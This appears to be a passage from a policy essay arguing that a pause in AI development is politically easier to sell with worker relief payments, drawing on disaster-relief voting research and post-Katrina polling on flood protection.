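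A pause is harder to sell than a flood barrier, which at least creates building jobs. Resilience measures, however, contain elements of both preparedness and relief. Modernising a state's unemployment computers before a pause is preparedness, and a senator who fights for it can expect little thanks. The weekly payments that follow are relief, in the form that voters reward. The $34 billion of unemployment benefits estimated earlier comes to about $100 for each American. In Healy and Malhotra's results, going from no relief to $100 a person is worth

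0.454 × ln(101) = 2.1 percentage points.

This is close to the gain that Spain's Socialists made in mining areas. But many people would blame a president for a recession that followed a pause, while they wouldn't blame one for a hurricane. The payments might therefore reduce the loss of votes without producing a gain.

The same incentives favour waiting for a failure and then paying the victims. A disaster can make voters value prevention, but perhaps not for long. After Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood protection. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection their top concern, though the two questions differed. Supporters of a pause might have a similarly short time to act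 after a serious AI failure, and would do better with a bill already written that included payments to workers. However, a pause adopted at that point could prevent only later failures.
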